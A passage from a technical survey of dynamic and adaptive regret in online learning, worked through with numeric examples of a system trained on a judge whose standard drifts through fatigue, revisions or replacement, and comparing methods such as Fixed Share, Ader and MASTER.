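Here u_t is the comparator's policy in round t, and ‖ ‖ is ordinary straight-line distance. The number of switches, S, counts how often the comparator changes, whatever the size of the change. The variation budget, V, which Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2013) introduced in *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization*, concerns the losses instead. For each pair of consecutive rounds, it takes the policy x whose loss changes most, and it limits the sum of these changes:

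Σ max_x |ℓ_{t+1}(x) − ℓ_t(x)| ≤ V

Suppose the policy is a single number between 0 and 1, such as how much detail an answer contains, and the loss is the distance between the system's number and the one the judge wants. Over 10,000 rounds, some possible patterns are:

| How the standard moves | P | S | Smallest V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slides evenly from 0 to 1 | 1 | 9,999 | 1 |
| Jumps once from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
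| Jumps once from 0.50 to 0.51 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Wanders by 0.001 up or down every round | 10 | 9,999 | 10 |

Path length is a suitable measure when the standard drifts slowly, because each tiny step adds as much to the number of switches, S, as a large one. When the standard changes only because a judge is replaced, S is more suitable, since each stretch between replacements is an ordinary problem with a fixed standard.

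Path length can overstate the difficulty of tracking a standard that drifts randomly. Patel (2026) notes in *When Is Tracking Affordable?* that a random walk with steps of size σ has a path length of about σT but a range of only about σ√T. In the last row of the table, the standard has a path length of 10 but typically ends up about 0.1 from where it started, so a policy that never changes would lose little.

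V is the natural measure of drift when a judge's verdicts are noisy but their average changes slowly. Besbes and colleagues calculate V from the expected losses and treat the noise separately, so V can be zero for a judge whose average verdict is steady, even if individual verdicts vary widely.

V can also be much larger or smaller than P. If a judge becomes stricter and adds 0.1 to every policy's loss, V is at least 0.1, but the best policy stays the same, so P is 0. Conversely, suppose two policies a distance of 1 apart have losses of 0.500 and 0.501, and the losses then swap. The best policy moves the full distance, although no loss has changed by more than 0.001.

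### The bound for online gradient descent

Online gradient descent moves the policy a short way downhill after every round:

x_{t+1} = Π(x_t − ηg_t)

The system's policy in round t is x_t, and g_t is the gradient, or slope, of the loss ℓ_t at that point. The step size η sets how far the policy moves. If a step takes the policy outside the allowed set, Π moves it to the nearest allowed one. The set is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. D is the largest distance between two allowed policies, and G is an upper limit on the length of g_t.

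A convex loss never falls below its tangent, so the regret in one round satisfies

ℓ_t(x_t) − ℓ_t(u_t) ≤ g_t · (x_t − u_t)

The update also changes the squared distance between the system and the comparator. Returning to the nearest allowed point cannot take the system further from any other allowed point, so

‖x_{t+1} − u_t‖² ≤ ‖x_t − ηg_t − u_t‖² = ‖x_t − u_t‖² − 2ηg_t · (x_t − u_t) + η²‖g_t‖²

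Combining the two lines, and using ‖g_t‖ ≤ G, gives the one-step inequality:

ℓ_t(x_t) − ℓ_t(u_t) ≤ (‖x_t − u_t‖² − ‖x_{t+1} − u_t‖²)/(2η) + ηG²/2

The system's regret in a round can exceed the small term ηG²/2 only if the update brings the system closer to the comparator. If the comparator never moves, this can't go on for long, because the squared distance to it can fall by at most D² in total.

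A moving comparator can undo some of that progress. Let a be the distance from x_{t+1} to the new comparator u_{t+1}, and b the distance to the old one, u_t. Then a² − b² = (a − b)(a + b). The difference a − b is at most the distance the comparator moved, and a + b is at most 2D. This gives

‖x_{t+1} − u_{t+1}‖² ≤ ‖x_{t+1} − u_t‖² + 2D‖u_{t+1} − u_t‖

Each move therefore adds at most 2D times its length to the squared distance. Now substitute this into the one-step inequality and add up all T rounds, setting u_{T+1} = u_T so that the last round adds no movement. The intermediate distances cancel. At most D² remains from the starting distance, along with 2DP from the comparator's movement and T copies of ηG²/2:

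dynamic regret ≤ (D² + 2DP)/(2η) + ηTG²/2

Orabona derives the same bound from a more general algorithm. It is smallest when its two terms are equal, which happens at η = √(D² + 2DP)/(G√T). The result is

dynamic regret ≤ G√(T(D² + 2DP))

### What the bound means in numbers

With D = G = 1, two policies can differ by at most 1 in loss per round, so no learner can have a regret above 10,000 over 10,000 rounds. The bounds for that many rounds are:

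| P | Best step size | Bound with best step | Per round | Bound with η = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.01 | 100 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 300 | 0.03 | 500 |
| 40 | 0.09 | 900 | 0.09 | 4,100 |
| 1,000 | 0.45 | 4,473 | 0.45 | 100,100 |
| 5,000 | 1.00 | 10,000 | 1.00 | 500,100 |

A path length P of 4 could mean the standard crosses the whole range four times or makes 40 moves of 0.1. Increasing the path length tenfold, from 4 to 40, only triples the bound. Near P = 5,000 the bound reaches 10,000 and is uninformative, because even a learner that ignores the judge meets it.

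The last column uses the step size that would be best for a fixed standard. At P = 40, its bound is more than four times as high as the best step size gives, and from P = 99 onwards it provides no useful guarantee. Long steps raise the bound when the standard never moves. With η = 0.09, it is about 456 instead of 100.

When a judge is replaced, counting switches can give a better bound than measuring path length. If a team replaces its judge three times at equal intervals and restarts training each time, it faces four problems of 2,500 rounds, each with a bound of 50, for a total of 200. The path-length bound is 265 if each replacement moves the standard by 1, but only 103 if each moves it by 0.01, in which case restarting gives the worse bound.

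### Following drift or averaging out noise

Short steps leave the system behind a moving standard, while long steps move it too far after each verdict, including mistaken ones. Suppose a standard slides from 0 to 1 over 10,000 rounds, and each verdict equals the standard plus a random error with standard deviation 0.3. After each verdict, the system moves a fraction η of the way towards that verdict, which is gradient descent on half the squared error with step size η. The system settles 0.0001/η behind the standard, and the noise scatters it around that point with a standard deviation of 0.3√(η/(2 − η)).

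| η | Lag | Scatter | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.100 | 0.007 | 0.100 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.021 | 0.024 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.069 | 0.069 |

With the longest step, the system follows the standard with almost no lag, but its error is nearly three times as large as with the middle step. A team that wants to react quickly to unexpected changes therefore has to accept more noise the rest of the time. When the team schedules a change itself, such as a new rubric on 1 July, it can use long steps briefly after that date and then return to short ones.

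Besbes and colleagues analyse the same trade-off for a learner that starts afresh every Δ rounds. Short batches leave little time to average out noise, and long ones mix verdicts from different standards. If the ordinary learner has a static regret of √Δ per batch, their bound is roughly

T/√Δ + 2ΔV

For T = 10,000 and V = 1, this comes to about 3,180 with batches of 10 rounds, 1,105 with batches of 184, and 5,200 with batches of 2,500. The best batch length is proportional to (T/V)^(2/3), which gives regret of order V^(1/3)T^(2/3).

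### Fatigue that returns every day

A revision adds to the path length once, but fatigue adds to it every day. Suppose raters label 1,000 outputs a day, and their standard moves down by 0.1 and back again over the day. This adds 0.2 to P. After N days, T = 1,000N and P = 0.2N, so with D = G = 1 the bound per round is

√((1 + 0.4N)/(1,000N))

As N grows, this approaches √0.0004, or 0.02. The table compares it with the bound for a single lasting revision of 0.1:

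| Days | One revision, bound per round | Daily swing, bound per round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.035 | 0.037 |
| 10 | 0.011 | 0.022 |
| 100 | 0.003 | 0.020 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.020 |

The two cases look alike on the first day. After that, the average loss from the revision shrinks as training continues, while the guarantee for the daily swing stops improving. Halving the limit of 0.02 would require cutting the movement per label to a quarter, for example by collecting 4,000 labels a day with the same swing.

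Following the swing may not be worthwhile. If the loss is the distance from the raters' current standard and the swing is even, a policy fixed at the midpoint is off by 0.025 on average, only slightly more than the 0.02 that the tracking bound allows. For swings below about 0.06, the fixed policy has the better guarantee.

If the swing comes from mistakes raters make when tired, a system that followed the swing perfectly would have zero dynamic regret. It would still be 0.05 away from their rested standard on average, no matter how long training lasted.

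Besbes and colleagues prove that if drift is steady, so that V grows in proportion to T as it does here, then for any learner there is a sequence of losses within that budget on which regret also grows in proportion to T. This is a worst case, and a daily cycle is easier because it is predictable.

Hall and Willett showed in 2013 how a learner can use such a pattern, and Zhang, Lu and Zhou (2018) improved their bound in *Adaptive Online Learning in Dynamic Environments*. The learner has a model Φ_t that predicts the comparator's next position, and the path length counts only departures from the prediction:

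P′ = Σ ‖u_{t+1} − Φ_t(u_t)‖

If the cycle is identical every day and the model is right, P′ is 0 and the average regret again tends to zero. If the predictions are off by a total of 0.02 a day, the long-run limit is about 0.006 instead of 0.02. But a team that knows the cycle this well could instead correct the labels back to the rested standard, which is probably the better use of that knowledge.

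### Why no method avoids the cost

Zinkevich proved in 2003 that gradient descent with the usual step size has dynamic regret of order √T(1 + P), shown in the last column of the first table of bounds. Tuning the step size to the correct P improves this to √(T(1 + P)), but for 15 years nobody had shown whether another method could do better against an arbitrary comparator sequence. Zhang and colleagues proved a matching lower bound, which shows that this rate is optimal, and gave a method that achieves it without knowing P.

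Their proof builds on a known result for fixed comparators. In a ball of diameter D, an adversary can force any learner to have a static regret of GD√T/2. If the comparator may travel a distance τ of at least D, the adversary divides the rounds into τ/D equal blocks, rounded up to a whole number, and plays a new game in each. The comparator can choose the best policy for each block, because the moves between blocks add up to at most τ. The learner's total regret is then at least

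(G/2)√(TDτ)

With D = G = 1 and T = 10,000, a path length of 4 allows four blocks of 2,500 rounds. Each block forces a regret of at least 25, so the total is at least 100. For P = 40 and P = 1,000, the lower bounds are 316 and 1,581. These are about a third of the upper bounds, so a better algorithm could improve the constant but not the rate.

Coin tosses show where this regret comes from. If a judge chooses between A and B by tossing a fair coin, no learner can do better than guess. After 2,500 tosses, one side will typically lead by about 40, so always choosing that side would have made about 20 fewer mistakes than guessing. The comparator is chosen after the results are known, so it gains this advantage again in every new block.

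Besbes and colleagues also proved a matching lower bound, of order V^(1/3)T^(2/3), for convex losses when the learner sees only noisy gradients. At the start of each batch, the adversary picks one of two nearly flat losses at random. The two losses have different best policies, but they are so similar that noise hides which one the adversary picked. Switching between them also uses little of the variation budget V, so a small budget allows many changes in the best policy. With V = 1 and a million rounds, the regret is of order 10,000, compared with 1,000 when nothing changes.

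### Choosing a comparator that does not chase noise

The derivation for gradient descent works for any comparator sequence, but much of the literature uses only the sequence of policies with the lowest loss in each round. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2021) explain in *Adaptivity and Non-stationarity* that losses may change because the environment has changed or because the round drew a different random sample. A comparator that picks the best policy for each round follows both kinds of change.

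Suppose a rater has a fixed standard but is noisy, and prefers A to B in 70% of rounds. A learner that always plays A disagrees with the rater in about 3,000 of 10,000 rounds, and no learner can expect to do better. The comparator that picks each round's winner never disagrees, so the best possible learner has a regret of about 3,000 against it. If A and B are a distance of 1 apart, this comparator also has a path length of about 4,200 even though the rater's standard never moves, because consecutive verdicts are independent and differ 42% of the time.

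Tracking this comparator makes the system worse. Zhang and colleagues mention a simple learner that plays the previous round's best policy, and its regret is at most on the order of the comparator's path length. Here the learner disagrees with the rater about 4,200 times. That is within this bound, but the learner makes 1,200 more errors than it would by always playing A.

Besbes and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the learner with the policy that has the lowest *expected* loss in each round. In the example, that policy is always A. But a team can't observe expected losses and has to estimate them from many verdicts.

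A guarantee that holds for every comparator sequence is more useful, because it also covers a comparator that changes only when the team adopts a revision. The path length P then depends on those decisions and can't be calculated from the verdicts. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2020) note in *Dynamic Regret of Convex and Smooth Functions* that P remains unknown even after the last round unless someone specifies the comparator. The losses still come from the judge's verdicts, so choosing a stable comparator does not remove the judge's errors from the training signal.

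A system can also have low regret without having learned what the judge wants. *Dynamic Inverse Optimization under Drift and Shocks* (2025) makes this point about estimating someone's changing objective from their decisions. Its dynamic bound limits the loss relative to a moving benchmark but does not imply that the method recovers the true objective in each round. If a judge barely distinguishes between two levels of detail, a system can choose the wrong one every time and still have almost no regret. That error may matter later, when a new kind of question makes the judge care about the difference.

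### Easier losses and recent advances

The rate √(T(1 + P)) is the best possible for convex losses in general, but some losses are easier. If they are also smooth, meaning that their slopes change gradually, and never negative, the two papers by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues replace T with quantities that can be much smaller. One of these is F, the comparator's own total loss. Leaving out constants, the bound becomes

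√((1 + P + F)(1 + P))

With T = 10,000, P = 4 and F = 100, this rate gives about 23, compared with 224 from the general rate. Tracking therefore has a lower regret bound when some policy can satisfy the judge almost completely at every stage.

Curved losses help too. These include squared error and, on bounded sets, the logistic loss that developers use to fit preference models. *From Switching to Dynamic Regret* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains why by approximating a moving comparator with one that switches only occasionally. If the approximation may be off by ε, it needs at most P/ε switches. Under a curved loss, each switch adds only a logarithmic amount of regret, but the approximation error adds at most a constant multiple of ε in every round. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the total for P = 1 and T = 10,000 is smallest at ε = 0.01, where it is about 200.

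Random rounding improves this. If the comparator is at 0.43 and the approximation can use only 0.4 and 0.5, it takes 0.5 with probability 30% and 0.4 otherwise, so its average is exactly 0.43. Using the same random draw in every round keeps switches rare. The errors then cancel on average, and only a term proportional to ε² remains. The total is of order

P/ε + Tε²

which gives T^(1/3)P^(2/3) at the best ε. In the example, this is about 43 instead of 200. The rounding appears only in the proof, so the system never has to do it.

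Dynamic regret can also grow with the number of adjustable parameters, d. Wang and colleagues' bound for exp-concave losses, a broad class of curved losses, contains a factor of d^(2/3). Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) reduced this factor to d^(1/3) in *Dimension-Optimal Dynamic Regret in Exp-Concave Online Learning* and proved that no method can do better, up to logarithmic factors. An AI research system running on GPT-5.6 Sol did nearly all the work, and the researchers then reviewed the results.

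The proof of their lower bound divides the rounds into blocks and gives each coordinate a new, hidden random target in each block. A single verdict gives information about only one coordinate, so the learner has to find every target again after each change. A judge who revises many criteria at once but comments on only one per output would create a similar problem.

With d = 100, a million rounds and P = 10, the old rate gives 10,000, the general rate about 3,160 and the new rate about 2,150, again without constants and logarithms. Curvature therefore improves on the general rate under the new result, but not under the old one. This advantage disappears once P exceeds roughly T/d². With a million parameters, even a path length of 1 would require about a trillion rounds before the new rate matched the general one, so the result is more relevant to a small model of the judge's preferences than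 to all the weights of a large language model.

### Limited feedback and limited movement

The bounds so far assume that the learner sees the slope of the loss, which shows it how to improve its policy. A judge who gives one score to one output reveals much less. *Non-stationary Bandit Convex Optimization* (2025) proves a lower bound of order d√(ST) for such feedback, even when the losses are smooth and curve upwards in every direction. With d = 10, S = 4 and T = 10,000, d√(ST) is 2,000, compared with a few hundred when the learner sees the slopes of general convex losses. Asking the judge what should change could therefore help more than collecting further scores.

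A system may also be unable to move as far as the standard does. Patel studies a learner whose total movement cannot exceed a fixed limit, M. Suppose the standard alternates between 0 and 1 every 1,000 rounds, starting at 0, for 10,000 rounds. It reverses nine times, so P = 9. A learner that knows the whole schedule can follow it without loss if M = 9. If M = 3, it can follow only three reversals before it has to stop moving, and it then spends 3,000 of the remaining rounds at the wrong end.

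In general, Patel proves that if M is below some constant fraction of P, the worst-case regret grows in proportion to T, even if the learner knows the comparator in advance. Gradient descent can make average regret vanish when M is much larger than D + P but still small compared with DT. The best possible rate between these cases is unknown. In simulations with P = √T and M = P/4, the limited learner's regret stayed near half the maximum as T rose from 250 to 8,000, while an unlimited learner's regret fell from 6% to 1.1% of the maximum.

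The result is different if the learner's movement is penalized instead of subject to a hard limit. *Revisiting Smoothed Online Learning* (2026) adds this movement to the learner's losses and still obtains the rate √(T(1 + P)).

A developer might deliberately impose a movement limit, for example by restricting how much a system can change between releases. If the judge's reversals come from fatigue, the system copies fewer of them under the limit. But the limit also slows the response to a legitimate revision, and a system that has used up its allowed movement following tired raters may be unable to follow the revision at all.

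## Algorithms for an unknown amount of drift

The best step size for gradient descent depends on the path length P, which is unknown during training, and a wrong guess can make the regret bound several times larger. How many old verdicts to keep and how often to restart also depend on the unknown drift. Some methods need a guess at the drift, some run many guesses in parallel, and others test for changes during training.

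### Forgetting at a fixed rate

The simplest methods discard old verdicts at a rate chosen in advance:

- With scheduled restarts, the learner starts afresh every Δ rounds.
- With a sliding window, it uses only the last w verdicts.
- With discounting, a verdict that is k rounds old has weight λ^k, where λ is slightly below 1. Over a long run the weights add up to 1/(1 − λ), the effective window in Yang, Yang and Zhang (2026), *Strongly Adaptive Online Learning Achieves Uniform Discounted Regret*. For λ = 0.99 it is 100 rounds.

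Suppose a learner always plays whichever of A and B the judge has preferred more often in the verdicts the learner remembers, and the judge switches from A to B. With a window of 100 rounds, the learner follows after 50 rounds. With discounting at λ = 0.99, it follows after 69, when the old verdicts have lost half their weight. With a restart every 100 rounds, the delay is between 0 and 50 rounds, depending on when the switch comes, but the learner has very few verdicts to use just after each restart.

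An algorithm with a shorter memory reacts faster to drift but makes more mistakes when the standard is steady. If a steady judge prefers A in 60% of rounds, the majority of the last 100 verdicts favours B about 2% of the time. If the algorithm uses only the last ten verdicts and breaks ties with a coin toss, it picks B 27% of the time. The step size of gradient descent also sets the length of its memory. According to Yang and colleagues, the right step for a given λ is proportional to √(1 − λ), so cutting the effective window from 10,000 rounds to 100 makes the right step ten times as long.

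Choosing the rate well requires knowing the drift. The restarts that Besbes and colleagues analyse need an upper limit on the variation budget V, and Zhang and colleagues point out that the resulting bound depends on this limit, not on the actual variation. A team that overestimates the drift therefore gets no better bound if the judge is steady. Fei, Yang and colleagues (2020) apply scheduled restarts to reinforcement learning in *Dynamic Regret of Policy Optimization in Non-stationary Environments*. One of their examples is a person who teaches a robot and changes the rewards as the robot improves. Their algorithm resets its policy every τ episodes, and they also assume that the learner has an upper limit on the drift.

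Even a team that knows the number of changes can lose a lot by restarting on a schedule. If all it knows about its learner is a static regret of √Δ over Δ rounds, it has to allow for losing every round of a block in which the standard changes. With S changes the bound is then

T/√Δ + SΔ

For T = 10,000 and S = 3, the best block length is about 141 rounds and the bound is about 1,265, compared with 200 for restarting at each change if the changes are equally spaced. Gradient descent does better than this worst case because its bound already covers a moving comparator. Many reinforcement learning methods have no such bound. Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, note that outside the simplest settings, fixed restarts, windows and discounting give regret of order L^(1/3)T^(2/3) at best, where L is the number of stretches between changes, while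 the optimal order is √(LT).

### Fixed Share

A learner choosing among a short list of policies can keep a weight for each and pick each with probability proportional to its weight. The standard rule, exponential weights, multiplies each policy's weight by exp(−η × loss) after every round, where η is the learning rate. This works well for a steady judge, but the weight of a losing policy shrinks without limit. Suppose there are two policies, η is 0.5, and the judge prefers A for 500 rounds, with a loss of 0 for the preferred policy and 1 for the other. B's weight falls to e^(−250) times A's. If the judge then switches to B, the ratio recovers by a factor of e^0.5 per round, so B needs another 500 rounds to match A's weight.

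Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, solved this problem with an algorithm called Fixed Share. After each update, the learner returns a small share of the total weight to the policies. In a version with a 1% share split evenly between A and B, the round has two steps:

1. Multiply each weight by exp(−0.5 × loss) and rescale the weights to add up to 1.
2. Multiply each weight by 0.99 and add 0.005.

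No weight can now fall below 0.5%. A policy at that floor overtakes the other within 11 rounds once the judge switches, because its weight starts 199 times smaller and grows relative to the other's by a factor of e^(0.5 × 11), or about 245. In the example, B's weight settles above the floor, at 1.25%, because B receives a new share in every round, and B overtakes A after eight rounds.

With a share of 1%, the learner keeps playing B in 1.25% of rounds while the judge prefers A, which adds about 125 losses over 10,000 rounds. Ordinary exponential weights would lose fewer than two rounds in total. A smaller share is a good tradeoff here. With 0.1%, the steady loss falls to about 13 rounds in 10,000, while the longest recovery rises only from 11 rounds to 16, because recovery time depends on the logarithm of the share.

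Fixed Share stores only one weight per policy and spends constant time on each. It suits sudden changes among a few known policies, such as a judge who alternates between two rubrics. Its regret against the best sequence with m switches among N policies is of order √(Tm(log T + log N)), but the right share depends on m. Orabona analyses a close relative that keeps every weight above a floor proportional to √(m/T), so the floor doubles when the expected number of switches quadruples. Bousquet, in *A Note on Parameter Tuning for On-line Shifting Algorithms*, shows how to tune the share automatically, but the method needs memory that grows with the number of policies times the number of rounds.

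### A guarantee on every stretch of rounds

A learner can have low regret over a whole run and still do badly for months after a change. Hazan and Seshadhri (2009), in *Efficient learning algorithms for changing environments*, describe ordinary regret minimisation as "too encumbered with the past" to shift quickly. They use adaptive regret, which is the largest static regret over any contiguous stretch of rounds. Their method runs copies of an ordinary learner that started at different times and gives more weight to the copies that are doing well. A copy that started after the judge changed was not trained on the old verdicts, so it soon outperforms the others. For exp-concave losses, adaptive regret grows only as log²T.

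For general convex losses, a single regret bound for all stretches is too loose for short ones. The best possible adaptive regret is of order √T, which is 100 for 10,000 rounds, so a learner could meet that limit while being wrong in every round of a 100-round stretch. In *Strongly Adaptive Online Learning*, Daniely, Gonen and Shalev-Shwartz (2015) therefore set a stricter standard. They call a learner strongly adaptive if its regret on every stretch of length τ is close to the best possible for τ rounds alone, which is of order √τ.

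Running a copy from every possible starting round would achieve this, but it would require 10,000 copies by round 10,000. Daniely and colleagues reduce the number by giving each copy a fixed lifetime. One series of copies lives for 1 round each, the next for 2, then 4, 8 and so on, and each copy is replaced when its lifetime ends. Only about log₂ t copies are active in round t, or 14 in round 10,000. A copy's weight starts at 1/√(its lifetime), or ½ if that is smaller, and grows whenever the copy does better than the learner as a whole. In each round the learner picks one copy at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and follows it.

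These lifetimes are enough because they can tile any stretch of rounds. Rounds 1 to 30, for example, divide into lifetimes of 1, 2, 4, 8, 8, 4, 2 and 1 rounds. Because the lengths rise and then fall geometrically, the sum of their square roots stays within a constant factor of the square root of the stretch's length. In this example, the sum is about 14.5 and √30 is about 5.5.

*Online Learning for Changing Environments using Coin Betting*, a 2017 paper that introduced a method called CBCE, later reduced the logarithmic factor in the bound. The 2026 edition of Orabona's textbook adds a simpler version that starts a new copy in every round. With D = G = 1, and taking √τ as the regret of a single copy, its regret on a stretch of τ rounds that starts in round s is at most

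√τ + √(2τ ln(eτs(s + 1) + 1)) + 1

### What this guarantees after one replacement

Suppose a team replaces its judge at about round 7,500 of 10,000 without telling the learner. By the formula above, the learner's loss over the last 2,500 rounds is at most about 416 more than that of the best single policy for the new judge, or 0.17 per round. A learner that restarted at the replacement would have a bound of 50. The guarantee also covers the rounds before the replacement and any shorter stretch after it, so the learner can't achieve a good average while doing badly in one period.

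The bound is uninformative for short stretches. For the first 62 rounds after the change, it exceeds the worst possible loss, so it doesn't rule out the learner being wrong every time. The efficient version has a much weaker guarantee. With the constants that Yang and colleagues give for CBCE, its bound for a stretch of τ rounds in a 10,000-round run is about 81√τ, which is below τ only for stretches of more than 6,600 rounds. The method may perform better in practice, but a safety argument that relies on the bound needs to include the constants.

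Adaptive regret also uses a fixed comparator within each stretch. If the new judge keeps drifting, the best single policy for 2,500 rounds may itself be poor, so an algorithm can do nearly as well as that policy and still perform badly. The team can't infer from low adaptive regret whether or when the judge changed. Like dynamic regret, adaptive regret measures agreement with whichever judge is scoring, even if the replacement is worse than the original.

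### From stretches to the whole run

A guarantee for each stretch gives one for a comparator that switches along with the judge. Divide the run at the judge's S changes, and call the lengths of the resulting S + 1 segments τ₁, τ₂ and so on. If the learner's regret on a segment is at most c√τ, its regret against the best policy for each segment is at most

c(√τ₁ + √τ₂ + …) ≤ c√((S + 1)T)

The inequality, a case of Cauchy–Schwarz, holds because the sum of the square roots is largest when the segments are equal. With 10,000 rounds and segments of 100, 900, 4,000 and 5,000, the square roots add up to about 174, compared with 200 for four equal segments. Regret is therefore of order √(ST), apart from logarithmic factors in c.

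The learner does not need to know how many changes there are or when they occur, because this information is used only in the analysis afterwards. A team that later accepts a single revision of the standard can therefore apply the bound with S = 1, as long as the judge applied the accepted standard in each period.

Yang and colleagues use a similar argument to avoid choosing a rate of forgetting. They show that discounted regret is a weighted average of the regrets over all stretches of rounds that end in the current one. With λ = 0.5 and three rounds, discounted regret gives the latest round a weight of 1, the one before it 1/2 and the oldest 1/4. This equals half the regret of the last round, plus a quarter of the total regret of the last two, plus a quarter of the total regret of all three.

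A strongly adaptive learner therefore has a bound that holds for every λ at once, of order √(log T/(1 − λ)) for convex losses. An earlier method, also from 2026, achieved this rate only for a limited range of λ and needed a specially designed combining rule. The new proof works with existing algorithms and also covers curved losses, for which the bound is of order log T × (1 + log(1/(1 − λ))). The constants matter here too, because with λ = 0.99 the weights add up to only 100, while CBCE's bound for 10,000 rounds is about 810.

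### Many step sizes at once

A standard that moves gradually may have no natural segments. For this case Zhang and colleagues proposed a method in 2018, called Ader, that runs gradient descent with many step sizes in parallel. In Orabona's version, each round goes as follows:

1. Every copy proposes a policy, and the learner plays their weighted average.
2. The learner observes the slope of the loss at that average and passes it to every copy.
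3. Each copy takes a step of its own size.
4. The learner lowers the weights of copies whose proposals did badly, using exponential weights.

Each step size is double the previous one, so some copy always has a step within a factor of two of the best. For 10,000 rounds with D = G = 1, ten copies are enough, with steps from 0.01 to 5.12. The original version of Ader measured a separate slope for each copy, but sharing one slope among them preserves the guarantee.

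The table compares Orabona's bound for Ader with the bounds for using a single step size, either the one tuned to the true P or the default of 0.01, which suits a fixed standard.

| Path length P | Step tuned to the true P | Step of 0.01 | Ader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 365 |
| 4 | 300 | 500 | 665 |
| 40 | 900 | 4,100 | 1,565 |
| 1,000 | 4,473 | 100,100 | 6,925 |

Ader's bound is worse than the default step's until P reaches about 7, which would mean that the standard crosses the whole range of policies seven times in 10,000 rounds. For a judge who changes only a little, the default step has the better guarantee. Ader protects against large drift, and its bound is never far above the tuned step's.

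Zhao and colleagues improve on Ader when the losses are smooth and change little from round to round. They replace T in the bound with the sum of the squared changes in slope, if that is smaller. If the slope changes by at most 0.01 per round, then after 10,000 rounds the sum is at most 1. The improvement comes from having each copy use the last slope to predict the next.

### When the judge scores only what the system produced

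Fixed Share, strongly adaptive methods and Ader all require feedback on how other policies would have done, or at least on which direction would have been better. Daniely and colleagues prove that no learner can be strongly adaptive if its only feedback is the score of its own output.

In the proof, option A always has a loss of 0.5 and option B a loss of 1. A learner with a regret of at most 100 over 10,000 rounds can therefore try B at most 200 times on average. If the run is divided into 400 stretches of 25 rounds, there is at least one stretch in which the learner tries B at most 0.5 times on average, so there is at least an even chance that it doesn't try B there at all. If B became perfect during that stretch only, the learner would probably never notice. Similarly, a system that has stopped writing long answers can't learn from its scores that the judge has come to prefer them. A modified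 Fixed Share still has a regret bound for the whole run in this setting, but no learner can have a useful bound for every short stretch.

Wei and Luo's method, MASTER, addresses this by occasionally starting from scratch. It takes an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm and runs it in blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on. Within each block it also schedules shorter copies at random. In a block of 1,024 rounds there are 64 slots for copies that last 16 rounds, and in a typical setting each slot is filled with probability 1/8, which gives eight such copies on average. Whichever scheduled copy is shortest makes the decisions, while the others pause. The fresh copies try options that the older ones have given up, and MASTER applies two tests to the results:

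- If a copy earns clearly more than the highest average reward that seemed possible, a better policy must have appeared.
- If the learner earns clearly less than predicted, its current policy must have become worse.

Either result triggers a complete restart. In most of the settings that Wei and Luo study, regret is of the optimal order, which is the smaller of √(LT) and V^(1/3)T^(2/3) + √T, even when L and V are unknown.

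Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024) show in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* that the tests are far too cautious for practical use. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no observed gap can exceed 1, but in a run of a million rounds the first test triggers only if the gap is at least 15.6. They calculate that a run must last at least 1.24 billion rounds before both tests can trigger, and by their formulas the second test alone needs about 80 million. With the settings that Wei and Luo recommend for a choice between two options, the minimum is 143 billion. The regret bound exceeds the worst possible loss for any run of up to 4 × 10¹⁴ rounds.

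In realistic runs, MASTER therefore restarts at random. In simulations where the rewards changed abruptly a few times, methods that restarted after a standard change-detection test consistently did better than MASTER. A team that trains on a judge's verdicts can also restart when its anchor items trigger an alarm. Unlike a test based on rewards, this alarm does not respond to harder questions from users.

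### Choosing a method

| Method | What the team must know | Computing cost | Sudden change | Gradual change | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled restarts | Rough amount of drift | One learner | Recovers by the next restart | Good if the schedule fits | Relearns in every block |
| Window or discounting | Rough amount of drift | One learner, plus stored verdicts for a window | Delay of about half the memory or more | Good if the memory fits | Permanent extra noise |
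| Fixed Share | List of policies, expected number of switches | One weight per policy | Very fast | Limited to steps between listed policies | Small permanent loss |
| Strongly adaptive | Nothing about the drift | About log₂ t copies | Fast, with a bound on every stretch | Good if little changes within a stretch | Larger bound by a logarithmic factor |
| Ader | Length of the run, range of policies, steepest slope | About ½ log₂ T copies | Covered through path length | Best suited | Bound of 365 instead of 100 |
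| MASTER | Regret rate of the basic learner | Several copies, one active at a time | Tests do not trigger in realistic runs | Same weakness | Some wasted exploration |

The estimates of the compute needed to run several copies apply only when each copy is small. It may be practical to run fourteen copies of a model that predicts a judge's preferences, but not fourteen copies of a large language model.

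### Changes with a known date

The team knows in advance when many changes of standard will happen, because it chooses the day a new rubric or judge takes over. Waiting to detect these changes only adds delay. In the Fixed Share example, the learner loses about eight rounds' worth of score after an unannounced switch, but fewer than two if the team resets both weights to 50% on the day of the switch.

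A full restart can be wasteful, though, since most revisions leave most of the standard alone. Gradient descent can keep its current policy and change only its step size. If the new best policy is a distance d from the current one, the same derivation as before gives a bound of dG√T with a step of d/(G√T). For a revision that moves the best policy by 0.1 and then stays in force for 2,500 rounds, the bound is 5, compared with 50 for a learner that starts from an arbitrary policy. Comparing the two judges side by side before the switch can roughly indicate how large the change will be.

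An unnecessary restart does less harm than a missed one. If the team restarts halfway through 10,000 rounds and the standard turns out to be the same, the bound rises from 100 to 141. Without a restart, a learner with a long memory could take thousands of rounds to adjust to a real change. The team can restart on known dates, but it still needs an adaptive method for other changes, because providers sometimes replace a model without notice and rater fatigue can set in at any time.

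### Following errors just as fast

All these methods react to verdicts, so they cannot distinguish a tired judge from one who has learned something. Suppose the judge in the Fixed Share example prefers A, the answer with checked sources, but favours the fluent answer B for the last 20 rounds of a shift because of fatigue. The learner switches to B eight rounds into the lapse and returns to A eight rounds after the judge has rested. It therefore favours B for 20 rounds, 12 during the lapse and 8 after it. Ordinary exponential weights with a 500-round lead for A would have favoured A throughout, because of the same slowness that made them useless after a real revision.

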